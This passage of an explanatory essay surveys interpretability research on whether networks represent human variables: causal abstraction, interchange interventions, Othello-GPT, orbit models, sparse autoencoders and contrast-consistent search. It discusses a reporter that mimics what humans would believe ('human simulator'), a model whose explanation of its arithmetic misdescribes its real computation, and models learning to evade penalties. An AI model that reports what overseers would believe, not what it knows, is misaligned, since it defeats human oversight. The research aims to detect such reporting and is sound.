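In *Returning to ARC* (summer 2026), ARC's returning executive director describes its current plan, which is to find explanations for why a network behaves well in training, use them to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and build a better training objective from those predictions. The plan assumes that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which the director thinks is very likely. It also assumes that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was, which the director gives less than even odds.

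According to the post, ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. This isn't directly comparable to Christiano's 50%, which concerned whether a solution exists, not whether ARC would find one in time. The post is also less optimistic than the 2021 report about training on human judgments. Penalising bad behaviour, it warns, may produce models that just try harder to avoid the penalty, and evidence from the last few years has made this look more likely. But the director thinks the bet is specific enough to fail visibly, and that if it does fail, there is a significant probability ARC will know within six to twelve months.

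## How can a proposed mapping be tested by intervening on a network?

Researchers can alter any activation in a neural network and rerun the rest of the computation, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy. If certain activations represent a human variable, altering them should change the output as a change in the variable would. This test gives a different kind of evidence from human answers to training questions, which can't show whether a reporter reads the predictor's own representation of the diamond.

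### What a probe can miss

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. Its first layer has one unit for each number. Its second layer has two units, which hold a and b + c, and the output is their sum. The network never computes a + b, but a probe on the first layer can do that addition itself, without error, by giving the first two units a weight of 1 and the third a weight of 0.

If the second layer also had a unit that held a + b but had no outgoing connections, a probe would find a + b there too, but deleting the unit would leave every output unchanged. A probe measures how well activations predict a variable, so it can't distinguish a variable that the network uses from one that is merely readable. For example, a vault probe might detect the diamond from a glint of light that the predictor encodes but doesn't use to forecast the next frame.

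### Causal abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction sets out the conditions a mapping must meet under interventions. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) develops the theory for neural networks. In the paper, a causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from the others. An intervention fixes some variables at chosen values, overriding their rules. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its inputs, activations and outputs. The algorithm "add the first two numbers, then add the third" is also a causal model, with far fewer variables.

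Let L be the detailed model and H the coarse one. A map τ takes each complete setting of L's variables to a setting of H's variables, and a second map ω matches interventions on L with interventions on H. H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Solve(L under i)) = Solve(H under ω(i))

"Solve" means running the model until every variable has a value. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and then run the coarse model. The two results must match. This resembles the earlier requirement that a mapping commute with updating, except that interventions replace time steps. Many interventions on a network, such as setting half of its units to arbitrary numbers, have no counterpart in the coarse model, so ω excludes them.

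Geiger and colleagues generalise a condition that Rubenstein and colleagues proposed in 2017. Beckers and Halpern (2019) made that condition stricter by giving each coarse variable its own group of detailed variables, with no overlap between groups, and called the result a constructive abstraction. Their theory allows for chance, but the version for neural networks leaves out probability, so it doesn't directly cover a human model with uncertain outcomes, such as the two-state model of the vault that is sometimes open.

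Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers. One unit holds the amount by which the first number exceeds the second, or 0 if it doesn't. Another holds the amount by which the second exceeds the first, or 0 if it doesn't. A third holds their sum, and the output is half the total of the three units. For 7 and 4, the units hold 3, 0 and 11, so the output is half of 14, which is 7. They obtain a coarse model by dropping the third unit, merging the other two into one variable and reducing its values to "yes" if the first number is larger and "no" otherwise. The coarse model outputs the first number for "yes" and the second for "no".

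They present this as a constructive abstraction, and it matches the network on every pair of inputs, but it fails when someone intervenes. Suppose the network receives 4 and 7, and its first two units are set to 3 and 0, the values they would have for 7 and 4. The coarse variable is then "yes", so the coarse model outputs the first number, 4. The network still outputs 7, which is half of 3 + 0 + 11, because its output depends on the size of the gap between the numbers and not on which unit holds it. A probe could read "the first number is larger" from these units perfectly, although the network doesn't use that fact to choose between the numbers.

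### Measuring an approximate match

Trained networks rarely satisfy an exact condition, so Geiger and colleagues also define a graded one. It requires a measure of the difference between two coarse settings, a probability distribution over interventions, and a way to summarise the differences, such as averaging them.

In one of their examples, the detailed model adds whole numbers, the coarse model adds only multiples of ten, and the mapping rounds each number down to the nearest multiple of ten. The sum of 12 and 25 is 37, which rounds to 30, and the coarse model also gives 30 because it adds 10 and 20. The sum of 17 and 25 is 42, which rounds to 40, but the coarse model still gives 30. The error is 10 whenever the last digits add up to ten or more. This happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, so the average error is 4.5.

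Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) use the largest error, which is 10 in this example, instead of the average. Like entropy, the average barely changes when a mapping fails only in the vault's rare cases of tampering.

### Swapping activations between two inputs

In an interchange intervention, researchers run the network on a source input and record the activations at some location. They then run it on a base input, replace the activations at that location with the recorded ones, and run the later layers on the result. Using recorded values helps because a group of units may have no interpretation at values that no input produces.

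Suppose someone claims that a certain location in a network that adds three numbers holds the sum of the first two. The base input is (1, 2, 3), which gives an output of 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6). In the coarse model, replacing the base's sum of 3 with the source's sum of 9 and then adding the base's third number gives 12. If the claim is true, replacing the contents of that location in the network with those from the source should also change the output from 6 to 12. The table shows the output for other possible contents of the location, and for a second source.

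| What the location holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
| b | 9 | 10 |
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| b + c | 12 | 16 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 19 |

Each number in the first source is three more than its counterpart in the base, so replacing any two of the base's numbers raises the output by six, to 12. An output of 12 is therefore weak evidence on its own. With the second source, each of the three possible pairs gives a different output.

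Researchers run many swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the coarse model's. If all six numbers are random digits from 0 to 9, a location that holds a + b scores 100%. One that holds b + c scores 6.7%, because it matches only when the first and third numbers change by the same amount.

For a small enough task, a computer can try every swap. Geiger and colleagues built a network for a task called hierarchical equality. The input is four shapes, and the answer is "true" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. The coarse algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. For the base "triangle, triangle, triangle, square", the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". In the source "square, triangle, triangle, triangle", the first pair doesn't match.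 Copying that result into the base run should change the answer to "true", and it does. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 531,441 of a base and two sources. Geiger and colleagues had chosen the network's weights by hand to follow the algorithm, and the network matched it in every case.

The same kind of swap could help to distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator. In the base scene, the diamond is on the pedestal and the camera works normally. In the source scene, a thief has taken the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The experimenter copies only the activations that supposedly represent the diamond from the source scene into the base scene. If they represent the diamond's presence, the predictor should now forecast an empty pedestal, because the diamond is gone and nothing blocks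 the camera. If they represent what a viewer would believe, the forecast should stay the same, because a viewer would see a diamond in both scenes. For this test, someone must know that the source scene includes a theft. It must also be possible to copy the activations for the diamond without copying those for the picture, and a messy ontology may not allow that.

### Finding the direction to replace

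Networks often spread a variable over many units, each of which also carries part of something else. Suppose an adding network represents S, the sum of the first two numbers, and c, the third, with two units p and q:

p = S + 2c and q = 2S − c

The output is (3p + q)/5, which equals S + c. For the base (1, 2, 3), p is 9 and q is 3. For the source (4, 5, 6), p is 21 and q is 12. Replacing the base's sum with the source's should give an output of 9 + 3 = 12. Replacing p alone gives 13.2, and replacing q alone gives 7.8, so neither unit represents S on its own. However, p + 2q equals 5S, and 2p − q equals 5c. If we take p + 2q from the source and 2p − q from the base, p and q both become 15, and the output is 12.

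Distributed alignment search, a method that Geiger and several co-authors devised, finds such combinations automatically. It learns a matrix R that rotates the activations into new coordinates. The method replaces k of those coordinates with the source's and rotates back:

new activations = R⁻¹(base coordinates to keep + source coordinates to insert)

Gradient descent adjusts R, leaving the network's own weights fixed, until the output after a swap matches the coarse model's prediction as often as possible. The researchers then measure accuracy on swaps held out from training. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applies the method to language models' use of pronouns and notes that the standard version requires a manual search for the best k. A variant called Boundless DAS learns how many coordinates to replace.

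In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) repeated the hierarchical equality experiment on trained networks. Each of the four objects was a list of four numbers. The networks had three layers of 16 units and answered over 99% of ordinary inputs correctly. With rotations, accuracy for the algorithm that checks both pairs was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones. One explanation is that the network has already combined the two results into an answer by then, so the separate results are harder to replace.

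Even a perfect score doesn't prove that the network computes the variable as a step. In the first layer of the network that adds b and c first, we can replace a + b while keeping a − b and c. The base's units change from (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 3), and the output is 12, as the wrong algorithm predicts. This works because the first layer holds all three numbers separately. The same replacement fails in the second layer, where b and c have already been added, so comparing layers helps show what the network does.

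Replacing a combination can also mislead when the swap relies on a unit that the network ignores. Suppose the output copies a unit that holds S + c, and a second unit, which connects to nothing, holds S − c. The first unit is 6 for the base and 15 for the source, and the second is 0 and 3. If we take their sum from the source and their difference from the base, the first unit becomes 12 and the test succeeds, as it does every time. But the swap needed the second unit to calculate the right change. Makelov and colleagues (2024) described "interpretability illusions" of this general kind, in which replacing a combination of activations changes the output through a different pathway from the one under study. Wu and colleagues replied that these cases may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether they count as errors depends on the definition of a cause.

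### If any interpretation is allowed

In the 1970s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that the truth of our sentences doesn't determine what our words refer to. If there are enough objects in the world, someone can always assign them to the words of a consistent theory so that every sentence comes out true. The assignment may be absurd, with "diamond" referring to eggs, but the sentences don't rule it out.

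Suppose the predictor has a different internal state for each of twenty scenes. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to answer "is the diamond there?" with yes or no across those scenes, and each is a function of the predictor's state. So any list of answers, even one that is wrong about every scene, is correct under some interpretation of the network.

A reporter could exploit this freedom by working out what a person would believe, then constructing an interpretation of the predictor's activations that makes the belief true. When a screen hides the theft, the reporter would answer "in room" and point to activations that mean "in room" under its interpretation. It would then be a human simulator that looked like a translator, and rewarding it for finding some interpretation that makes the human answers true would not discourage this.

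Something else has to pick out the intended interpretation. Some philosophers of language hold that what a word refers to depends partly on its history. "Neptune" refers to a particular planet because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and later speakers learned the name from them. Similarly, researchers could follow a network through training and record which activations began to respond to diamonds, and when. Interventions seem to constrain the interpretation more directly. Without them, an arbitrary interpretation has to fit only what the network did, but a swap tests what it would have done in another state.

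### Perfect scores from untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues proved that interventions are not enough to test a mapping if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. They allow any invertible function of a layer's activations in place of the rotation R. Under some assumptions, for every algorithm and every network that solve the same task, there is such a function that gives perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

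Two of the assumptions make this possible. Each layer must retain enough information to recover the whole input, and every possible output must have some layer state that produces it. The map can then recover the input from the activations, calculate the algorithm's variable and store it in one coordinate, with the remaining information in the others. After a swap, the map can convert the mixed coordinates back into activations that produce whatever output the algorithm predicts. The map therefore computes the algorithm, and the network only converts the resulting activations into an answer.

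In the network that starts by adding b and c, the second layer violates the assumption that the input can be recovered from a layer's activations, because (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) produce the same activations there. Real networks seem to come closer to satisfying this assumption. When Sutter and colleagues passed 1,280,000 random inputs through their equality network, no two produced the same internal state. The other assumptions are that the possible inputs can be listed, that the network has enough units in a suitable order to match the algorithm's steps, and that the network solves the task.

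The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, and finding it could be impossible in practice. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained invertible neural networks as maps. On the equality task, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, including the third, where it had dropped before. They then tested a network with random weights, which had learned nothing. The most complex map still reached over 80% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

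Their second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A typical input was "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and the correct continuation was "Juana". The coarse algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the second sentence begins with the first or second name, then chooses the other name. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. But the non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size.

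The model gave the right name after every swap even though it can't do the task, so the ability must have come from the map. Comparing the score with the model's ordinary performance reveals this. When the same sentence is both base and source, the swap leaves the activations unchanged because the map is invertible, so the model gives its usual answer. Geiger and colleagues note that if every swap is of this kind, interchange intervention accuracy equals ordinary accuracy.

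### Simpler maps and harder tests

One response is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues followed the 410-million-parameter model through training, and it began to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map scored nearly 100% from the start, while the score for rotations rose roughly in line with the model's own ability. This suggests that rotations measure something about the model. Sutter and colleagues find this interpretation tempting but can't justify it formally, and they note that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* uses only rotations.

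The restriction makes sense only if networks store the variables in a form that rotations can isolate. Some evidence suggests that they don't always. Other researchers have found that language models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. A rotation can still handle a circle by isolating the plane that contains it, so that both coordinates can be replaced at once. But there is no general reason for a network built from non-linear steps to keep every variable in a separate set of directions. Limiting complexity has the same drawback here as in training a reporter, because the correct mapping may be complicated.

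Researchers had a similar argument about probes, because a powerful probe might learn to calculate a variable instead of finding it in the network. They never settled it, but their proposals included measuring how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, and reporting its accuracy together with its complexity. Arora and colleagues (2024) applied the first proposal to causal abstraction.

A second response is to test the map on inputs that differ more from its training examples. In the main language experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training set. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100%, and the rotation did reasonably well. The earlier success on the untrained model apparently depended on names from the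 map's training set.

Memorisation also appears in their results for a third equality algorithm, which copies the first object and leaves the rest to the final step. A map trained on 1,000 swaps scored over 99% on those swaps, but one trained on 1,280,000 could not exceed 55% even on its training set.

Testing a map on new inputs can miss some false matches. On the equality task, the test inputs were fresh random numbers, and the complex map still scored over 80% on the untrained network. A map that has itself learned to compare the objects will also work on new objects. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network helps detect this, because a high score there shows how much the map can do alone.

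For the SmartVault, the equivalent of new names would be a kind of tampering that the researchers knew about but had not used to train the map. Such a test would still leave out tricks that nobody knows about, as the labels for a reporter do.

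## Do today's networks represent the world in variables that people recognise?

A mapping is easiest to check when people already know the facts behind the data. Researchers have therefore looked for human variables in networks that learned a board game, the orbits of planets or arithmetic. In some cases they found the human variable after slightly changing its definition, while in others the network reached the right answer by a method that people don't use.

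### A board that nobody showed the network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was a single token, with one token for each of the 60 squares that are empty at the start, and the network had to predict a legal next move. It was not told the rules, shown the board or told which squares were neighbours.

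The trained network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained one. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and retrained the network. Its error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which use only weighted sums of the activations, were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. A probe with an extra non-linear layer was wrong as little as 1.7% of the time on the trained network, compared with about 25% on the untrained one. They concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form. When they adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite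 colour, the network mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used linear probes on the same trained network to classify each disc as the current player's or the opponent's. The probes were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for linear probes that classified discs as black or white.

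A little algebra explains the gap. Write +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and +1 for black's turns and −1 for white's. Then:

colour = owner × turn

The colour is the product of the owner and the turn, which a weighted sum can't compute. If the owner and the turn are independent and each is equally often +1 and −1, no weighted sum of the two is correlated with the colour. A linear probe could still identify the empty squares, which make up about 53% of the total, and guess the colour of the rest. It would then be right 53 + 47/2 = 76.5% of the time, close to the observed score. In the example of the vault with two locks, the human variable also depended on two of the AI's variables together.

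Nanda and colleagues confirmed their reading by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations to flip a disc. The network's list of legal moves then contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations unchanged. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same encoding, even in a single-layer network. They point out that it suits the game because whether a move is legal depends on who owns the discs, not on their colour.

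The first linear probes scored low because of a mismatch that can be written in one line of algebra, although researchers had to discover it. Any player would recognise "mine" and "yours", but other parts of the network look less familiar. From about the middle of the game, the network often settles on the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board becomes readable. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it has several circuits, some of which find legal moves without the full board. The board still matters late in the game, because editing the network's representation of it at that stage changes the predicted moves as expected, with 0.11 errors on average.

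### What the network does with a new task

Later researchers have mostly supported the idea that such networks track the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeats the study with larger language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and claims more direct evidence for this idea. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates its representation of the board and then works out the legal moves.

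Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained networks a little further on new tasks and examined how the networks generalised, rather than reading their activations. For each task, they randomly labelled every board 0 or 1 and showed the network 100 labelled examples. A network that generalises by board should give the same answer when two different orders of moves lead to the same board, and should often give different answers for different boards.

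A transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same design without Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained network was more likely to confuse two different boards if they had the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues infer that it sorts positions partly by which moves can come next.

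This is compatible with the probe results, because a network can contain an editable representation of the board while further training makes little use of it. A random label for a whole board is also an odd thing to learn, and the same networks did much better on questions a person might ask. After training to predict which player has more discs, the transformer already trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one without that earlier training.

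The result still matters for ontology identification, because a reporter also learns from a limited set of labels. If it inherits the predictor's way of grouping situations by what comes next, it may treat a real diamond and a perfect fake alike, since both lead to the same footage.

### Kepler or Newton

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton explained them by a force that depends on mass and distance. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for) above 0.9999.

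They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. They supplied the correct force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system, and the network predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test on thousands of simulated systems, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of the network's predictions gave five different formulas, and none was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. When they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered the correct law all five times.

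Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three general language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without saying what the values represented, and asked it to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. Much stronger models have since replaced these three.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so the tokens themselves carried no information about which bins were close together in space. In the network they released, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the tokens with an R² of only 0.86, too rough for calculating distances. Liu and colleagues used plain numbers instead, and added noise during training so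 that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use.

Newton's law needs only the last two. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(next) ≈ 2r(now) − r(before) − Δt² × GM × r(now)/|r(now)|³

where G is the gravitational constant and M is the mass of the sun. Suppose GM is 1, the time step is 0.2, and a planet moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). The formula gives a horizontal position of 2 − 0.980 − 0.04 = 0.980 and a vertical position of 0.199, which is the next point on a circular orbit.

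The table shows how well linear probes could read the two kinds of variable.

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network represented Newton's variable when given two positions and Kepler's when given a hundred. The longer history also gave better predictions, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. So the more accurate predictor used variables that people recognise, though not the ones Vafa and colleagues had tested for.

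Liu and colleagues studied a simpler simulation, with a single planet and a fixed sun. They used probes but did not alter any activations, so they leave open whether the networks use these variables. The force in this simulation also depends only on the planet's position, so it is always a function of the network's state in the weak sense discussed earlier. The two networks differ in how much calculation the reader has to add. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can only find a quantity that someone has thought to look for. A researcher who had never heard of ellipses could easily have concluded that the second network had no coherent description of an orbit.

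### Adding without carrying

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a more readable replacement for parts of the model, with 30 million features, which are units that are inactive on most text and often have a meaning people can name. They then traced how the features influenced one another and tested the results by changing features in the original model.

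To add 36 and 59, the model uses two pathways at once. One estimates the sum, with a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60" leading to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other works out only the last digit, with "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leading to "ends in 5". The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. Once the last digit is known, any estimate that is off by less than five is enough to identify the sum.

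When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The traced features were the same as before and did not carry out this procedure. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learns to describe calculations by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to calculate by a separate process. Its description was closer to a human simulator's answer than to a direct translator's.

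The final digits, 6 and 9, imply a carry, so a probe might well find it in the activations, but the traced calculation doesn't depend on it. The "6 plus 9" feature does pass an intervention test, even in a task that isn't posed as arithmetic. It was active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose year of publication can be found by adding 1959 to the volume number. The model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", it predicted 1998.

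In other cases, the model's steps look more like a person's. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates features for Texas and then answers Austin. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with those for California, and the answer became Sacramento. But they also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route.

We can't estimate from these examples how much of the model works in human terms. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to publish successes. But the addition result may be fairly typical. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) cites several studies suggesting that other language models also add by combining different remainders. A number's last digit is one such remainder, left after dividing by ten.

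### A list of concepts that depends on the random seed

The Othello and orbit studies began with a human variable and searched for it. A sparse autoencoder works in the opposite direction, by splitting a network's activations into candidate concepts that people then try to name. It is needed because single units tend to respond to many unrelated things. If h is the list of activations at some point in a network, the autoencoder computes

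z = σ(W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The list z is usually much longer than h, and each entry says how strongly one feature is present. The function σ sets most entries to zero, and each column of W₂ is the direction in which a feature pushes the activations. Training adjusts the numbers so that ĥ is close to h while few features are active. Suppose the activations are (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could use 3 units of the first direction and 4 of the second, but training pushes it towards using 5 units of the third, because that takes only one feature. After training, a researcher or another language model reads the texts that activate each feature and writes a description of it.

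If a network had one true list of concepts, two autoencoders trained on it should find the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. They matched the features one to one to maximise total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its input weights and its output weights both gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold allows directions up to about 46 degrees apart, which is generous, since unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart.

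On Pythia 160M, a small language model, the autoencoders had about 33,000 features, and 42% were shared between runs. On the larger Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, only 30% were. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features appeared in no other run. Some of these features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while the most similar feature in another run responded to single characters inside longer words. Runs overlapped less when the autoencoders were larger, and more when they were trained for longer or were of an older type. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of what the model uses.

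Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues give a more encouraging account of the disagreement in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, higher than in the earlier study, but they used smaller autoencoders, a different model and a looser matching rule. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

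Removing some of the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. More unstable features were removed because they are active less often. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. Word fragments were mentioned in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

Together, the unstable features of different runs covered much the same region of the activation space. For example, suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle. One run might use directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another might use directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each direction is at least 60 degrees from every direction in the other run, so none would count as shared, but both sets describe the same plane. The same ambiguity exists between the rotated variables z₁, z₂ and u, v. A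 stable feature could be a node in the usual sense, but for the unstable features, the whole plane is a better candidate.

Redundancy makes it even harder to identify a single set of nodes as the AI's. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes addition in Claude as a combination of heuristics. It also reports a circuit that appeared to have three essential connections, but removing any one of them left another route that was sufficient for the task. A diagram of such a circuit shows one way the network can produce its answer, and other diagrams may be equally accurate.

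This doesn't rule out a mapping, because a mapping takes the whole state of the AI's model and gives the same answers however anyone divides that state into nodes. The division affects how simple the mapping looks and whether an experimenter can change one human variable without disturbing the rest. It also limits what people can learn from a list of features, because a missing concept may only mean that a particular run of the autoencoder divided the space differently. A meaningful description of a feature is weak evidence too. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which autoencoders trained on networks with random weights still produced features with plausible descriptions.

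### Do networks converge on one description?

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as models improve, their representations are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model learns from pictures and another from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. If different networks came to represent the world in the same way, people would have to learn only one unfamiliar ontology, and it might be close to their own.

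For their evidence, Huh and colleagues took a set of items and found, for each one, the items whose activations were closest to its own in each network. If the three closest to "dog" are "wolf", "cat" and "fox" in one network and "wolf", "cat" and "horse" in the other, the overlap is two thirds. The average overlap across all items rose as the models became more capable. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the link between performance and similarity is limited to this measure, and that researchers still don't agree on what the models are supposed to be converging to.

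In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) tested whether the trend towards greater similarity among larger networks was an artefact of their size. Two networks can score above zero by chance, and the chance score depends on the measure and the networks. For example, if researchers report the best match among all pairs of layers, two 12-layer networks give them 144 pairs to choose from and two 48-layer networks give them 2,304, so the larger networks are more likely to score high by chance. Shuffling the items in one network, so that "dog" lines up with a random word in the other, shows what the score would be without any real correspondence. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend in overall similarity largely disappeared after this correction. Larger networks still increasingly matched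 in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

The evidence therefore supports only a weaker form of the hypothesis. Better models tend to represent the same things as similar, at least locally, but the evidence that their whole representations take on the same shape was mostly a statistical artefact.

An embedding is a list of numbers that a network produces to represent a text. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents a method, vec2vec, that learns to translate one network's embeddings into another's by mapping both into a common space. It needs no examples of the same text embedded by both networks. For one pair of networks, the translated embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the correct ones, and for 99% of texts the correct embedding was the closest match among thousands. For another pair, the figures were 0.87 and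 95%.

This would be impossible if the two networks arranged texts in unrelated ways. The study also shows that average similarity can be misleading. For the second pair, a standard method of matching the two sets reached a cosine similarity of 0.85, almost as high as vec2vec's. Its translations pointed in roughly the right direction but mixed up the texts. It identified essentially none of them, and the correct text ranked about 2,700th on average.

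### Similar distances, different variables

Even a perfect match of distances wouldn't show that two minds use the same variables. Rotating z₁ and z₂ into u and v leaves the distances between objects unchanged, although neither u nor v corresponds to z₁ or z₂.

Conversely, two networks can have exactly the same variables but differ in which objects they represent as alike. Suppose both record size and colour, and an object at (0, 0) has neighbours at (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). The second neighbour is closer. If one network gives colour ten times as much weight, the second neighbour moves to (0, 5) in that network, and the first is now closer.

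*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related philosophical objection to the Platonic hypothesis. Without a rule that settles what an internal state is about, agreement between networks may reflect a spurious correlation instead of a shared grasp of reality. Philosophers call one version of this the disjunction problem. A state that is active for both diamonds and convincing fakes could mean either "diamond" or "diamond or convincing fake". Two networks with this state will agree whichever it means. The paper recommends studying how a network uses a representation in a task, which is also the purpose of interventions.

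The same caution applies to comparisons with people. Psychologists often measure how similar objects seem to people by showing someone three of them and asking which is the odd one out. Thousands of such choices give a map of these similarities, which researchers can compare with the distances between a network's representations of the same objects. Other researchers compare networks with recordings of brain activity. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats these recordings as another view of the same world, alongside pictures and text, and tests whether the factors that are supposed to make models converge also bring them closer to the brain. A close match would mean that people and networks group things in similar ways, which would make a simple translation between them more likely but would not provide one.

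For the SmartVault, a close match with human judgments could even be a bad sign. People who judged scenes by their footage would rate a real diamond and a flawless fake as very similar, but a predictor that represents the theft should distinguish them.

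## Can a trained translator report what a network represents?

The studies of Othello and planetary orbits looked for human variables inside a network. To learn where the diamond is, a person also needs a tool that turns the network's activations into an answer. Any such tool is an attempted mapping, called a reporter in the SmartVault example. A high test score is little evidence that a reporter is a direct translator unless the test includes cases where a direct translator and a human simulator would give different answers.

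### A probe that needs no labels

Most probes learn from labels that people supply, and some of those labels may be wrong. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, which largely does without them. The method writes each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". A probe reads the activations for both versions and gives each a probability of being true. If the two probabilities are p₁ and p₂, training minimises

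(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one, as they should. The second penalizes a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything, which would give a loss of 0.25. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

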